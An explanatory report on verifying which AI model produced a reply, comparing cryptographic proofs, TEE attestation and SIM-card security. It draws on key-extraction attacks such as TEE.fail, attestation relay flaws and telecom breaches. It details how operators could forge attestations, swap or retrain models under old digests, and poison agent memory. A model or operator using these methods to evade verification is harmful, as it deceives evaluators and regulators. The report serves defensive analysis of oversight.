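Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, keeps the weights private and proves only a random sample of the work. The provider runs its ordinary model, commits to a record of the run, and then proves that the sampled pieces are correct within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, the chance that k samples include some of it is

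1 − (1 − σ)^k

With σ at one half and 105 samples, a cheating provider escapes detection about once in 4 × 10^31 attempts. Song requires such a low chance because a provider can privately redo its commitment until it gets samples that let it pass. Song allows for 2^64 tries.

By default, the system gives no protection against a provider who skips just under half of the computation or substitutes just under half of the tokens. A provider who sends the whole request to a cheaper model exceeds that threshold and gets caught. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples instead of 105, which makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. In tests on five models, the rounding tolerance caused no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. But even with sampling, proofs still take a lot of computation. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time to make one for a model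 with only 0.6 billion weights.

Several providers can also run the same request and settle any disagreement by checking the disputed step. Xia and colleagues note that this works as long as one provider is honest. A private model usually has only one provider, so there is no second result to compare.

The approaches compare as follows. The first two rows draw on the hardware designs described earlier.

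| Approach | What the verifier must trust | Added cost | What a valid result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records from a TEE, as in KNOX | The chip makers' keys, the TEE and the approved program | Under 1% for the records; from under 7% to 62.8% for the TEE | The approved program linked this reply to these weights |
| Sealed module | The module's maker and its seal | Target of under 10%; no complete device exists | The module used these weights for this reply, if it signs replies |
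| FlashProve | Cryptography and the verifier program | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time of prefill | The committed model ranks this token highest after this text |
| Sable | Cryptography and the verifier program | For Qwen2.5-32B, about 90 times the time of ordinary 8-bit serving at 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times that of Sable's own whole-number serving program | The whole reply came from the committed weights |
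| FlashProve-Next | Cryptography, the verifier program and the rounding tolerance | Grows with the number of samples | Bad work and bad tokens are each below a public limit |
| TOPLOC | The verifier's own copy of the weights, the input and the seed | The verifier runs the model again | The model's internal numbers nearly match |
| Sentinel tokens | The encryption and the list of scores | Three extra tokens, plus the private computation | The stated public model processed the sentinels |

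## Whether a key stays secret from whoever holds the chip

Attestation and sealed modules, unlike proof systems such as FlashProve, need a secret key in the operator's hardware, and an operator who extracted that key could forge any statement. For example, a developer that retrained its model after an evaluation could attach the digest of the old weights to every new reply and sign both. The claim about the key would still be true, because a genuine key had produced the signature, but nothing would support the claims about the machine, weights and output.

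Home operators have tolerated a similar risk for decades, since any customer can remove a SIM card from the phone and study it for as long as they like. Supporters and critics of attestation disagree about whether an AI verifier can tolerate it too.

### What "tamper-resistant" means

A tamper-resistant chip takes a lot of effort to break into. No maker can promise that a chip will withstand every attack, so specialist laboratories try to measure how much effort a successful attack would take. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how they do this for smart cards.

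The laboratory attacks samples of the card and awards points for what the attack required, including time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge of the design. More points mean a stronger card. There are two scores, one for devising the attack and showing that it works, and one for repeating it on another card with the help of written instructions. The laboratory adds them together. These are the usual points for time:

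| Time needed | Points for devising the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |

An attack that took three weeks to devise and two days to repeat would get 7 points for time, 3 for devising it and 4 for repeating it. If the first attack exposes a master key that all the cards share, the laboratory gives no points for repeating it, because the attacker already has the other cards' key.

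Testing a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months, according to ENISA, and testing a card built on a certified chip takes one to three. A good result therefore means competent people spent a few months looking for a cheap attack and did not find one. Somebody with more money, or with a method invented later, may still succeed.

3GPP's specifications do not cover the evaluation of SIM cards and set no minimum score, so a card's strength depends largely on how much testing its maker and the home operator will pay for.

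### Keys from eight SIM cards

In *Small Tweaks do Not Help* (2015), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested eight commercial SIM cards, five for 3G and three for 4G, from several mobile companies and manufacturers. With physical access to the cards and laboratory equipment, they recovered K and the other secrets from all eight. Three cards took ten minutes each, and the slowest took 80 minutes. The recovered secrets are enough to make a working copy of a card, which someone can use to eavesdrop on the subscriber and get past security checks that rely on one-time passwords sent to the phone.

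The cards used the MILENAGE algorithms, which build on AES, a widely used cipher. They ran AES without the known protections against physical attack; the researchers found no flaw in AES itself. On five of the cards, the home operator had also replaced some of MILENAGE's public constants with secret ones. These did not protect K, and recovering them as well took about an hour.

Card makers who left the protections out could have included them with the cipher they had. Helena Handschuh, who helped design MILENAGE and later worked for the security company Rambus, said on the company's blog that the designers chose AES in 2001 partly because card makers could easily add such protections to it.

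Money is a more likely explanation. *Cloning 3G/4G SIM Cards with a PC and an Oscilloscope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2015) points out that makers of cheap devices have little to spend on security evaluation, although a flaw in a device that sells in huge numbers can do great damage. AI servers are expensive, so their makers could afford much more testing per machine.

Liu and colleagues tested only eight cards and do not claim that they were typical. The experiments took place more than a year before publication. They warned the mobile companies, which were working on safer cards by the time the paper appeared.

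Card makers have since gained their own evaluation scheme for eSIMs, the cards that can download a subscription over the network. As GSMA's *eUICC Security Assurance Principles* (2025) describes it, the manufacturer hires a licensed laboratory to test the product against "state-of-the-art attackers", and a separate certification body decides whether it passes. A certificate lasts five years, and renewing it requires a fresh analysis against current attacks, even if the product has not changed. One large manufacturer, Thales, has obtained a certificate, according to Rogerson's *GSMA certifies Thales eSIM for security*. The scheme does not cover ordinary SIM cards, and eSIMs have had failures too, including the theft of a certificate in 2025.

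### Keys from fully updated servers

In October 2025, researchers disclosed a comparable result for servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers needed physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, both of which an operator has.

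The researchers obtained attestation keys from Intel servers with every security update installed. Intel's system rated those servers as fully up to date, so a verifier that checked the rating would have found nothing wrong. The keys let them sign a report about any software, whether or not it was running in a TEE.

The researchers defeated the evidence for a GPU without NVIDIA's key. Once they could forge the Intel processor's signature, which joins the two chips' reports, they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran AI software with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

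On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers recovered signing keys that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine. Designs such as KNOX sign the record of each reply with this kind of key, so an operator of such a machine could presumably forge those records without extracting the processor's own attestation key.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that Intel did not design the product to withstand them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. CyberInsider reported that NVIDIA acknowledged the findings.

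An older Intel paper had already described these limits, saying that TDX defends only against "limited forms" of attack by people with physical access to the memory. A later Intel technical paper (2026) describes more precisely what Intel's processors do for data in memory.

| Protection for data in memory | Against hostile software | Against physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the data secret | Yes | Partial |
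| Detecting changes to the data | Yes | None, or partial in the stronger of two modes |
| Preventing the reuse of old data | Yes | None |

The partial secrecy protects against an intruder who sees the encrypted memory only once, but not against someone who can keep watching as the data changes, as an operator can.

The SIM cards and the servers failed in different ways. The card makers were supposed to keep K safe from whoever held the card, but eight cards lacked the necessary protections. A better card solves that problem. Intel and AMD, however, never promised to keep a determined operator out. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the weakness in existing processors with an update, and the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

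Companies that build services on these chips have often promised more than the chip makers do. Chuang and colleagues found several services that used TEEs so that customers would not have to trust whoever ran the machines. One was BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month for the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from them undetected.

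### Why a stolen key does more harm in a data centre

The person with the easiest access to a SIM card usually has little reason to attack it. A subscriber who extracts K can copy the card, but calls from both cards go on the same bill. A thief gains more, but needs someone else's card for long enough to copy it. An AI operator already owns the chip, can spend months attacking it in private, and is the party the verifier suspects. If it can forge the proof, it gains from every reply it serves from a cheaper or retrained model.

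An attacker may also have more time with an AI chip than with a SIM card. In an example from ENISA, a company cancels a card with its own individual key within days of hearing that the card is lost, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card holds a key that works across the whole system, even an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile. A chip maker can revoke a stolen attestation key only if it learns of the theft, and an operator who has broken into its own chip will not report it.

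K never has to leave the SIM card, but a server's programs and data are far too large to fit inside its processor, so most of them are stored in encrypted form in separate memory chips. Intel's older TEE for personal computers encrypted its memory more strongly but protected at most 512 megabytes, too little for even Llama-3.1-8B, which takes up 15 gigabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption in the server version so that it could protect a terabyte. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's servers hold the attestation key itself in main memory.

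Keeping the secret small and inside the chip doesn't guarantee that it stays secret, as the eight SIM cards showed, but it gives the designer much less to protect.

The last difference is that a stolen K gives access to one subscriber's account, while a thief with one attestation key can vouch for any software on any number of machines if the verifier accepts every genuine Intel chip. The risk is much lower if the verifier accepts only chips on a list, because a key from any other chip is then useless to the thief.

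Secret, a blockchain network worth about $57 million, shows the danger of the first kind of rule. All of its validators, the machines that run the network, shared one master key inside their TEEs. By breaking into a single machine, the researchers could obtain that key and use it to read the whole network's private data. A developer takes a similar risk if it releases the key to its encrypted weights to any server with a valid report, because one customer with a forged report could steal the model.

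### Guarded sites

If a chip can't protect its key from whoever holds it, the alternative is to control who holds it. The researchers needed physical access to the server to carry out their attack. Sakurai considers a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026 and proposes a guarded site instead. Services that rely on TEEs seem to agree since the disclosure, according to Chuang and colleagues, and several are adding checks on where a machine is or which chips they will accept.

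Mobile companies already rely on secure locations to protect keys in their own equipment. 5G base stations, like SIM cards, hold long-term keys, and 3GPP allows the whole station to be placed in a physically secure location. Customers carry their SIM cards with them, so the card itself has to protect the key.

A remote verifier still needs evidence that a chip is in a guarded building. Most of the proposals use the unique identifying number that appears in each processor's attestation evidence. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs the site signs a certificate for each of its processors. The verifier checks the attestation as usual and then confirms that the number in it matches the certificate. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere fails this test, because the chip maker's own certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in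 Sakurai's tests.

Intel has proposed something similar since the attacks became public. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Flashbots, which runs several services on rented TEEs, designed another scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance. It has two roots of trust, the chip maker and the data centre operator.

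The schemes differ mainly in whom they ask the verifier to trust, on top of the chip maker.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What the verifier must also trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's keys for cloud providers | AMD, for providers registered with it | The provider's physical security |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager | The signer's word and the owner's physical security |
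| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | That organisation's physical security and suppliers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre's operator | The operator's physical security and a further security component on the host |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, by majority vote | The members and their checks, which can include visits in person |

None of these schemes measures how well the site is guarded. Sakurai excludes attackers who can get at the organisation's machines, whether through bad management or tampering before delivery. Bronk and colleagues give the verifier the owner's name and leave the verifier to decide how much to trust that owner. Intel's software makes the endorsement valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. If the owner sold the server after two years, the old endorsement could remain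 valid for another three unless the signer had a separate way to cancel it.

The value of a guarded site therefore depends on who runs it. If the developer under suspicion rents its servers from a large cloud company, the guards work for the cloud company, and the developer would need help from inside that company to get at a chip. The cloud company has many other customers who would leave if they found out it had helped. The evaluator has to trust the cloud company as well, but it probably has less reason to cheat than the developer does.

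If the developer owns the data centre, the same certificate gives a verifier very little assurance, because the developer being checked also employs the guards, keeps the list of chips and signs the statement that the chips are safe. The verifier then needs its own people in the building, or at least its own seals on the machines.

### Inspection and seals

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data centre, so Baker and colleagues propose a random sample, which works well against widespread tampering. If an operator has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the operator may need only one stolen key, and if it has tampered with only one chip, the inspectors' chance of finding it falls to 3%. The verifier can make one key less useful by checking whether any chip has signed for more work than one chip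 can do, such as a thousand machines' worth of replies.

Inspections also depend on tampering leaving visible signs. A tamper-evident enclosure can't be opened without leaving a visible trace, and the enclosure proposed for FlexHEG would also wipe the key. If the seal only leaves a trace, the thief keeps the key. When inspectors find a broken seal in June that they last saw intact in March, the verifier has to doubt everything the chip signed in between.

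Inspection requires trust in the inspectors and in whoever made the seals, and the operator has to let the inspectors in. Two governments checking on each other might accept these conditions, and each might insist on sending its own inspectors. A customer who wants to know which model answered a question over the internet cannot inspect anything and would have to rely on an inspector's published findings.

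## Whether a valid answer shows what is running

If every chip keeps its key secret, a valid signature proves that a genuine chip made it. A verifier of AI models also wants to know which machine the chip is in, which weights that machine has loaded, and whether those weights produced a particular reply.

A SIM card gives no comparable information about a phone. AKA uses nothing from the phone in its calculations, so the card works in any compatible phone and gives the same response whether or not the phone has spyware.

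Phones have a separate way to prove what software they run, using evidence from the phone's own chip. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes how a key the manufacturer certified at the factory lets a server check that it is dealing with a genuine app on an unmodified device. A SIM-like token in an AI server would share the SIM card's limitation, because an operator could move it from a server with the evaluated model to one with a retrained model, and the token would give the same responses.

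### Which machine is answering

A valid signature supports the machine claim only if the processor's unique number matches an entry on a list of approved machines and the signed report covers the verifier's own connection. If the report doesn't cover that connection, the verifier could check one machine and then send its questions to another.

Two papers found faults in how several products tie the report to the connection. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that connections using Intel's RA-TLS or a draft internet standard could end at any server running the same software in a TEE. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and Meta's AI, where a customer could accept evidence from the wrong machine.

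The draft standard was withdrawn on 23 July 2026, a day after an industry consortium archived its own affected code. In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's AI as vulnerable. Contrast may have been fixed since then, because OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026) lists only versions before 1.16.0 as affected. In the abstract of a talk also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar says that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the weakness.

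The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a working group on attested connections called *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Its charter calls for researchers to formally analyse the new protocol while the group is still writing it. By October 2026, the group had adopted only a document on use cases, and the competing protocols were still individual proposals.

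Specialists disagree about when these weaknesses matter. Sakurai argues that connecting to the wrong machine is dangerous only if someone can physically attack that machine, and that exploiting the second weakness requires a leaked key. Sardar and colleagues argue that the failures don't depend on physical access. For example, a machine with a faulty source of random numbers might generate keys that an attacker can predict.

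If an evaluator only wants to identify the model, a connection that ends at another uncompromised machine does little harm, because that machine runs the same approved program. But an operator who has broken into one machine could steer everyone's connections to it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes a partial remedy in which the customer's software sends no questions until it has checked evidence about that connection's key.

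None of this shows where the machine is. A listed processor keeps its number when an operator moves it to another building. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG devices could verify their approximate location, and could disable an AI chip that cannot show it is near a trusted landmark.

### Approved software, unknown weights

Prem, which sells confidential AI services, warns customers that a manufacturer's valid signature does not prove that the measured software is an approved version. Before sending a question, Prem's customer-side program therefore checks the signature, the fresh challenge, and the chip's settings, and compares the measurements with an approved list.

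Evidence can pass all four checks without identifying the weights, because a program that can serve many models has the same measurement whichever one it loads. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that not all services measure the model today.

Bednar found this gap in Venice, a commercial service that sells access to AI models and has an encrypted option that relies on TEEs. Bednar wrote a program that connects to Venice and spent a few days testing what the service's attestation covers. The program encrypts a question on the customer's computer. A gateway run by another company, Phala, decrypts the question inside a TEE and passes it to a second protected machine, which forwards it to a server with a GPU.

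Bednar could verify the chain as far as the second machine, and found several limits:

- The serving software and the model's weights were outside the measured claims.
- The gateway built its program each time it started, instead of running a fixed program with a known measurement.
- Somebody might have added an administrator's login to the gateway, and the attestation would not reveal it.
- The gateway recorded the result of its check on the next machine, but a failed check did not necessarily stop the request.

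Venice sells the option as a way to keep questions private, and Bednar still considers the evidence much better than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs. For an evaluator, though, the first limit is decisive, because Venice or its suppliers could replace the model without changing anything the customer checks. Bednar also cites Andrew Miller, whose public dashboard tests about twenty such providers every day. Miller's separate report on Venice likewise found attestation covered only parts of the system.

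WhatsApp's optional AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, use a design that does account for the weights. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a public log of the programs, model weights and other files that its protected servers use. Another company, currently Cloudflare, keeps the log. The user's phone compares the server's measurements with the log before it sends any messages.

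The log is meant to make secret changes detectable. If Meta replaced the weights with ones that were not in the log, the check should fail. If Meta logged the new weights first, outsiders could see that something had changed. But they could not tell from a digest whether the new model refuses fewer requests, so an evaluator would have to repeat the tests. The phone also has to be connected to the same server whose evidence it checks, and Sardar and colleagues found a weakness in this link in products including Meta's AI.

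### Adapters, precision and prompts

A digest of the main weights file still doesn't cover everything that determines how a model behaves. An operator could change at least three other things without altering that file.

The first is an adapter, like those that Taalas's HC1 chip accepts. If a weight in the main file is 0.37 and the adapter adds 0.04, the model calculates with 0.41, but the main file's digest is still correct. A verifier therefore needs the adapter's own digest, or a statement that the program loaded no adapter. That statement is reliable only if the approved program records every adapter it loads. Otherwise, a missing entry could mean either that the program loaded no adapter or that it failed to record one.

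A program may also round the weights as it loads them, to save memory. If it rounded to the nearest 0.05, a weight of 0.37 would become 0.35 and one of 0.41 would become 0.40. A program that computed the digest before rounding would report the digest of the original file, even though the model was running on the rounded weights. The record would have to state how the weights were rounded.

The operator could instead load a file of already rounded weights. Its digest would differ completely from the original's, so the verifier could tell that the file was different, but not whether it was a faithful 8-bit copy of the evaluated model or another model altogether. Somebody therefore has to make or test the 8-bit copy and add its digest to the approved list. A company that serves the same model at several precisions needs a separate digest on the list for each one.

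The system prompt also needs its own entry, because the weights digest doesn't cover it and developers revise prompts much more often than they retrain models. A verifier can then see that only the prompt has changed and decide whether a new test is needed. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed WhatsApp's system, lists prompts and the software images for the TEEs among the items with their own proofs in the public log.

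| What the operator does | Digest of the main weights file | What the record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loads an adapter | Unchanged | The adapter's digest |
| Rounds the weights while loading them | Unchanged, if the program computes it first | The method of conversion and the new precision |
| Loads a file of rounded weights | Different | An approved digest for that version |
| Changes the system prompt | Unchanged | The prompt's digest |

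AI agents have a longer list, because they read web pages and documents and may keep notes from earlier tasks. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, warns that an agent can run exactly the right code and still be corrupted by what it reads. Attackers might plant misleading material in an agent's long-term memory that takes effect later. A verifier cannot approve every web page in advance. At best, the record can include digests of what the agent read, so that an investigator who has copies of that material can later reconstruct what happened.

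### Linking an output to a machine's state

Even a complete record of what a machine has loaded does not show that a given reply came from that machine. Sokolov tested a way to link the reply to the record in an experiment on one ordinary computer.

The experiment concerned an AI agent's log, which records what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. Sokolov compares such a log to an aircraft crew's own log, and hardware evidence to the sealed flight recorder. The crew's log may be honest, but it comes from the people whose conduct is in question.

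The hardware in this design is a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds measurements in protected registers and signs them on request. Sokolov used a program that imitates a TPM. It signed a statement of this form:

S = Sign(R0, R1, R2, R3, D)

Of the four register values, R0 to R2 recorded a simulated start-up, and R3 was a digest standing in for the model. D combined the SHA-256 digest of the agent's outcome with the verifier's fresh challenge. If anyone changed the outcome afterwards, D would no longer match and the signature check would fail.

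Sokolov ran four tests, and each gave the intended result.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct measurements and a fresh challenge | Accepted |
| A different digest in the model's register | Valid signature, but the measurements did not match |
| An old statement sent in reply to a new challenge | Rejected as out of date |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine statement | Rejected |

Sokolov gives five caveats:

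1. The TPM was a program, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well real hardware protects a key.
2. The verifier was also a simplified stand-in. It checked the signature, the challenge and the measurements, but not the manufacturer's certificates.
3. Sokolov made up the agent's log. It exercised the link between the log and the signature, but not the behaviour of a real agent.
4. The names for the verdicts may not fit the standard formats for attestation results, which are still drafts.
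5. Each verdict had only one test. Sokolov tried an old statement but not an expired certificate, and changed a stand-in digest instead of measuring a real model file.

The last caveat, that the outcome was a fixed value rather than a model's reply, matters most for identifying weights. The experiment shows that the components work together and that nobody can later swap one outcome for another, but it doesn't test whether a model with the stated digest produced the outcome. A TPM signs whatever value the software gives it for D. If the software submitted a reply from a cheaper model on another machine, the signature would be just as valid.

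The verifier therefore has to trust the measured program to submit only its own model's replies, as with KNOX's signed records. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require this trust.

### Replies that nobody can reproduce

A verifier with a copy of the weights might try to check a reply by running the same question again. This is difficult because most chatbots choose partly at random among likely words. Suppose a model gives "warm" a 60% chance and "mild" a 40% chance as the next word. If the provider's run produced "warm" and the verifier's produces "mild", the difference is weak evidence of cheating, because two runs of the right model would often differ in this way.

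Sokolov points out that a signed link between an outcome and a machine remains valid despite this randomness, because it records which outcome occurred. To make the outcome reproducible, the record would also need to include the settings for choosing words and the random-number generator's starting state. Even then, the verifier would have to use the same numerical software and hardware arrangement to avoid differences in rounding.

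Several models may also contribute to one reply. In WhatsApp's system, a coordinating program can combine their work, and some of them may only classify the input. Meta says these programs use attested connections to one another. The record would need the digest of every model that contributed. If it listed only the model that wrote the final text, an operator could replace the model that decides which requests to refuse, and the record would look the same.

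Commercial services add another gap by spreading customers across many servers. Prem's software can reuse a successful check for 30 seconds, and it tags each question with an identifier linking it to the attested servers. Prem says this does not prove every detail of how its system schedules requests or divides them among machines. Some replies include a model name, but Prem warns against treating it as a substitute for evidence. A customer who needs the output claim would want a signed record for each reply.

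### Other models on other machines

A developer could solve all these problems, supply a correct record with each of a million replies, and still run a different model on the next rack without sending any records for it. Similarly, a mobile network can confirm that a subscriber's card is genuine, but it cannot tell from the card whether the subscriber owns a second phone with another company's card in it.

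Customers of a public service can partly deal with this by rejecting any reply without a record. In the evaluator's case, the developer would then have to serve the retrained model under that model's own digest or lose those customers. But a developer may also use models internally, where customers don't see the replies, and a regulator worried about such use needs evidence about all the computing that took place.

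Several published proposals, including FlexHEG's receipts, would check for undeclared work by adding up the work of many chips. A data centre with 1,000 chips can supply 1,000 chip-hours of work in an hour. If the receipts cover 960 chip-hours, the other 40 may have been idle time, or they may have been used to serve an undeclared model to a small group of users. The verifier would need evidence that the chips were idle and a good estimate of how much work each chip can do.

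Petrie and colleagues also describe using such totals to support claims about training, such as that nobody had trained a model above some limit on a particular set of devices. To keep each device's software up to date, the device's guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless updates arrived at regular intervals, such as every three months.

A limit on training would help to detect a large new model, but not the change that worries the evaluator, which is retraining a finished model to refuse less often. That can take very little computation, and the experiment that undermined a model's safety training cost less than $0.20. To find a model altered like that, the accounting would have to identify the weights used in every task, including small ones.

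Even complete accounts would miss chips that the verifier doesn't know about, such as ordinary GPUs that a developer rents in another country under a subsidiary's name. The verifier would need other methods, such as checking sales records or carrying out inspections, to find those.

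## Who else holds the keys

Even a perfect SIM card could not keep K secret by itself, because the home operator needs a copy to prepare challenges. Someone who can't get the key out of the card can try to steal the operator's copy.

The card maker usually has a copy of the key too. 3GPP's *Study on Long Term Key Update Procedures (LTKUP)* (2019) explains that the maker typically generates a random key, K, for each card and sends the keys to the home operator in batches, often covering 10,000 to 100,000 subscriptions. The maker also keeps copies for an agreed time. 3GPP lists seven ways K might leak, and only two involve an attack on the card. The other five are a break-in at the factory, interception of the keys on their way to the home operator, a break-in at the home operator, a dishonest employee at either company, and a configuration mistake.

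Attestation needs no second copy of a chip's private key, because verifiers check the chip's signatures with its public key. Someone who stole a verifier's public keys could not use them to forge a report.

### Evidence that the verifier could have forged

A shared key suits a mobile company because the company mostly wants to convince itself that a card is genuine. If it forged a response from a customer's card, it would deceive only itself. The arrangement works less well in a dispute. A customer who denies making a call has little reason to accept a correct RES as proof, since the company could have computed the same number.

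Disputes would matter much more between governments. Suppose two countries agree not to run a certain kind of model, and each gives the other a copy of the keys in its AI chips. One of them publishes a record, with a valid code, showing that the other has broken the agreement. The accused country replies that its rival forged the record. A third country can't tell who is lying, because both had the keys.

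If the chip signed the record with a private key, the accuser could not have forged the record without stealing that key. But the third country relies on a certificate from the chip's maker to know that the key belongs to a real chip. If the maker is in the accuser's country, the accused can say that the maker certified a key on an ordinary computer and that the accuser used that key to sign whatever it liked.

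A public-key design therefore removes the need for a database of chips' secrets, but it adds a key that the maker uses to sign certificates. Someone who stole that key could forge certificates for any number of chips that don't exist.

### The SK Telecom breach

In April 2025, attackers stole the authentication keys of nearly all the customers of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile company. The company stored the keys in its home subscriber servers, which in newer networks do the job of the authentication centre. The attackers copied 9.82 gigabytes of data, including phone numbers and about 26.96 million IMSIs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025).

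Investigators traced the attack back almost four years:

- **August 2021:** The attackers installed malicious software on a server that was reachable from the internet. It held unencrypted passwords for other servers.
- **December 2021:** They used those passwords to reach a home subscriber server.
- **February 2022:** SK Telecom noticed a server restarting abnormally. It dealt with the problem internally, checked one of six logs and did not tell the authorities.
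- **18 April 2025:** The attackers copied the data from three home subscriber servers.

The December date and the number of servers come from Asia Business Daily's *Government*, an article on the science ministry's final report. Investigators inspected all 42,605 of SK Telecom's servers for the report and found 33 types of malware on 28 of them. The ministry concluded that the company had been negligent and had to waive termination fees for customers who left.

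South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), investigated separately and fined SK Telecom a record 134.8 billion won, about $97 million. It found that the company had stored 26,144,363 authentication keys unencrypted, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025). SK Telecom knew that its rivals LG Uplus and KT had encrypted theirs since 2011 and 2014, respectively. It had also left a known flaw in its servers' operating system unpatched for more than eight years after a fix became available. SK Telecom has since gone to court over the fine, according to a news report on the US Trade Representative's website.

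GSMA's *FS.43 Security Guidelines for User Equipment and UICC Credential Storage* (2019) already covered how mobile companies should store these credentials in their own networks, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the association recommends encryption. Encryption would have made the stolen files much less useful, unless the attackers also got the decryption key. That key needs careful protection too, because some part of the home operator's system has to use K each time it prepares a challenge.

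The attackers did not have to open any cards. The laboratory that extracted keys from eight SIM cards needed at least ten minutes for each, so extracting 26 million keys that way would take about 500 years, even with all the cards in hand. At 16 bytes each, 26 million keys would fit on one compact disc.

### Twenty-three million new cards

Customers couldn't change the stolen secret as they would a password, because it was inside the SIM card, so SK Telecom offered every customer a free replacement. The exchange began on 28 April for 23 million users, and Asia News Network's *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in South Korean telecom data breach* (2025) describes long queues at the shops.

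The company's two stopgaps were a protection service that stops a customer's SIM from working in an unregistered phone and a system for spotting cloned cards on the network. *Mind the SIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither made the stolen keys useless, and treats new cards as the main remedy. Only 50,000 customers had the protection service when the breach came to light.

Lee and colleagues interviewed 33 South Koreans from July onwards. Of the 17 who were SK Telecom customers, nine had replaced their cards. The sample is too small to estimate a national rate, but it suggests that many people leave a compromised key in use even when a new one is free. Criminals also exploited the offer of new cards. USFK, the US military command in South Korea, passed on a warning from the science ministry about phishing messages that offered a "free SIM replacement".

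The ministry found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen data to clone a card. However, SK Telecom had no logs for about two and a half years of the intrusion, so investigators could not rule out earlier leaks. By early July the company had lost more than 800,000 customers and promised to spend $514 million on rebuilding trust, according to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach*.

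### One certificate, several mobile operators

The eSIM system relies on certificates and is closer to attestation. An eSIM downloads its subscription, including K, as a profile. Before sending a profile, a mobile operator's server checks a certificate showing that the recipient is a genuine eSIM chip. It then encrypts the profile so that only that chip can read it. A developer relies on the same kind of check when it releases the key to its encrypted weights only to an attested server.

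In 2025, the security company AG Security Research obtained the private key behind a certificate in one product from Kigen, which makes software for eSIMs. With that key, the researchers could obtain profiles from several mobile operators in readable form. The operators' servers accepted the certificate because it was genuine, and they could not detect that its key had been extracted from the chip.

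Kigen's response, the security bulletin *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025), traces the problem to a standard test profile that manufacturers throughout the industry use to check a device's radio. To install a malicious program, an attacker needs physical access to the chip and certain publicly known keys. According to Kigen, most eSIM chips are not vulnerable, because they either can't be forced into test mode or don't contain those keys. The company sent a patch to all its customers and helped write a safer version of the test profile. The bulletin does not mention the certificate or the mobile operators' profiles.

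These conditions are less reassuring for AI than for telephones. A thief has to get hold of somebody's phone, but an AI operator has physical access to its own chips every day. A patch also can't protect a key that somebody has already copied, so every server that accepts that key's certificate has to start rejecting it.

A breach at KT shows what can happen when that takes too long. KT had installed small base stations in customers' homes and businesses to improve coverage, and some went missing. Attackers copied the credentials from lost stations into their own equipment, which gave them access to KT's network for nearly a year (PIPC, 2026). Telecompaper's *Korea Telecom fined KRW 54 bn over femtocell breach that compromised network* identifies the credentials as certificates. KT had made them valid for ten years and had not restricted where on the internet a station could connect from.

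The attackers at KT intercepted payment codes sent to customers' phones, and 368 people lost about 240 million won in total. The regulator's list of leaked data does not include K, so the customers' SIM keys were apparently safe. At SK Telecom, attackers took nearly all of the keys, but the ministry found no such losses from cloning.

### The parties behind an attestation

Several parties have to do their jobs honestly and competently before a signed report from an AI server means anything.

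| Job | Who does it today | What a dishonest or hacked party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | Companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA | Keep a copy of the key, or build in a weakness |
| Signing the chip's certificate | The chip's maker | Certify a key that is not in a chip |
| Publishing the expected measurements | The maker for its firmware; the service provider or outside reviewers for the program that runs the model | Approve a program that reports false digests |
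| Publishing the expected digest of the weights | The evaluator or the developer | List a model that nobody has tested |
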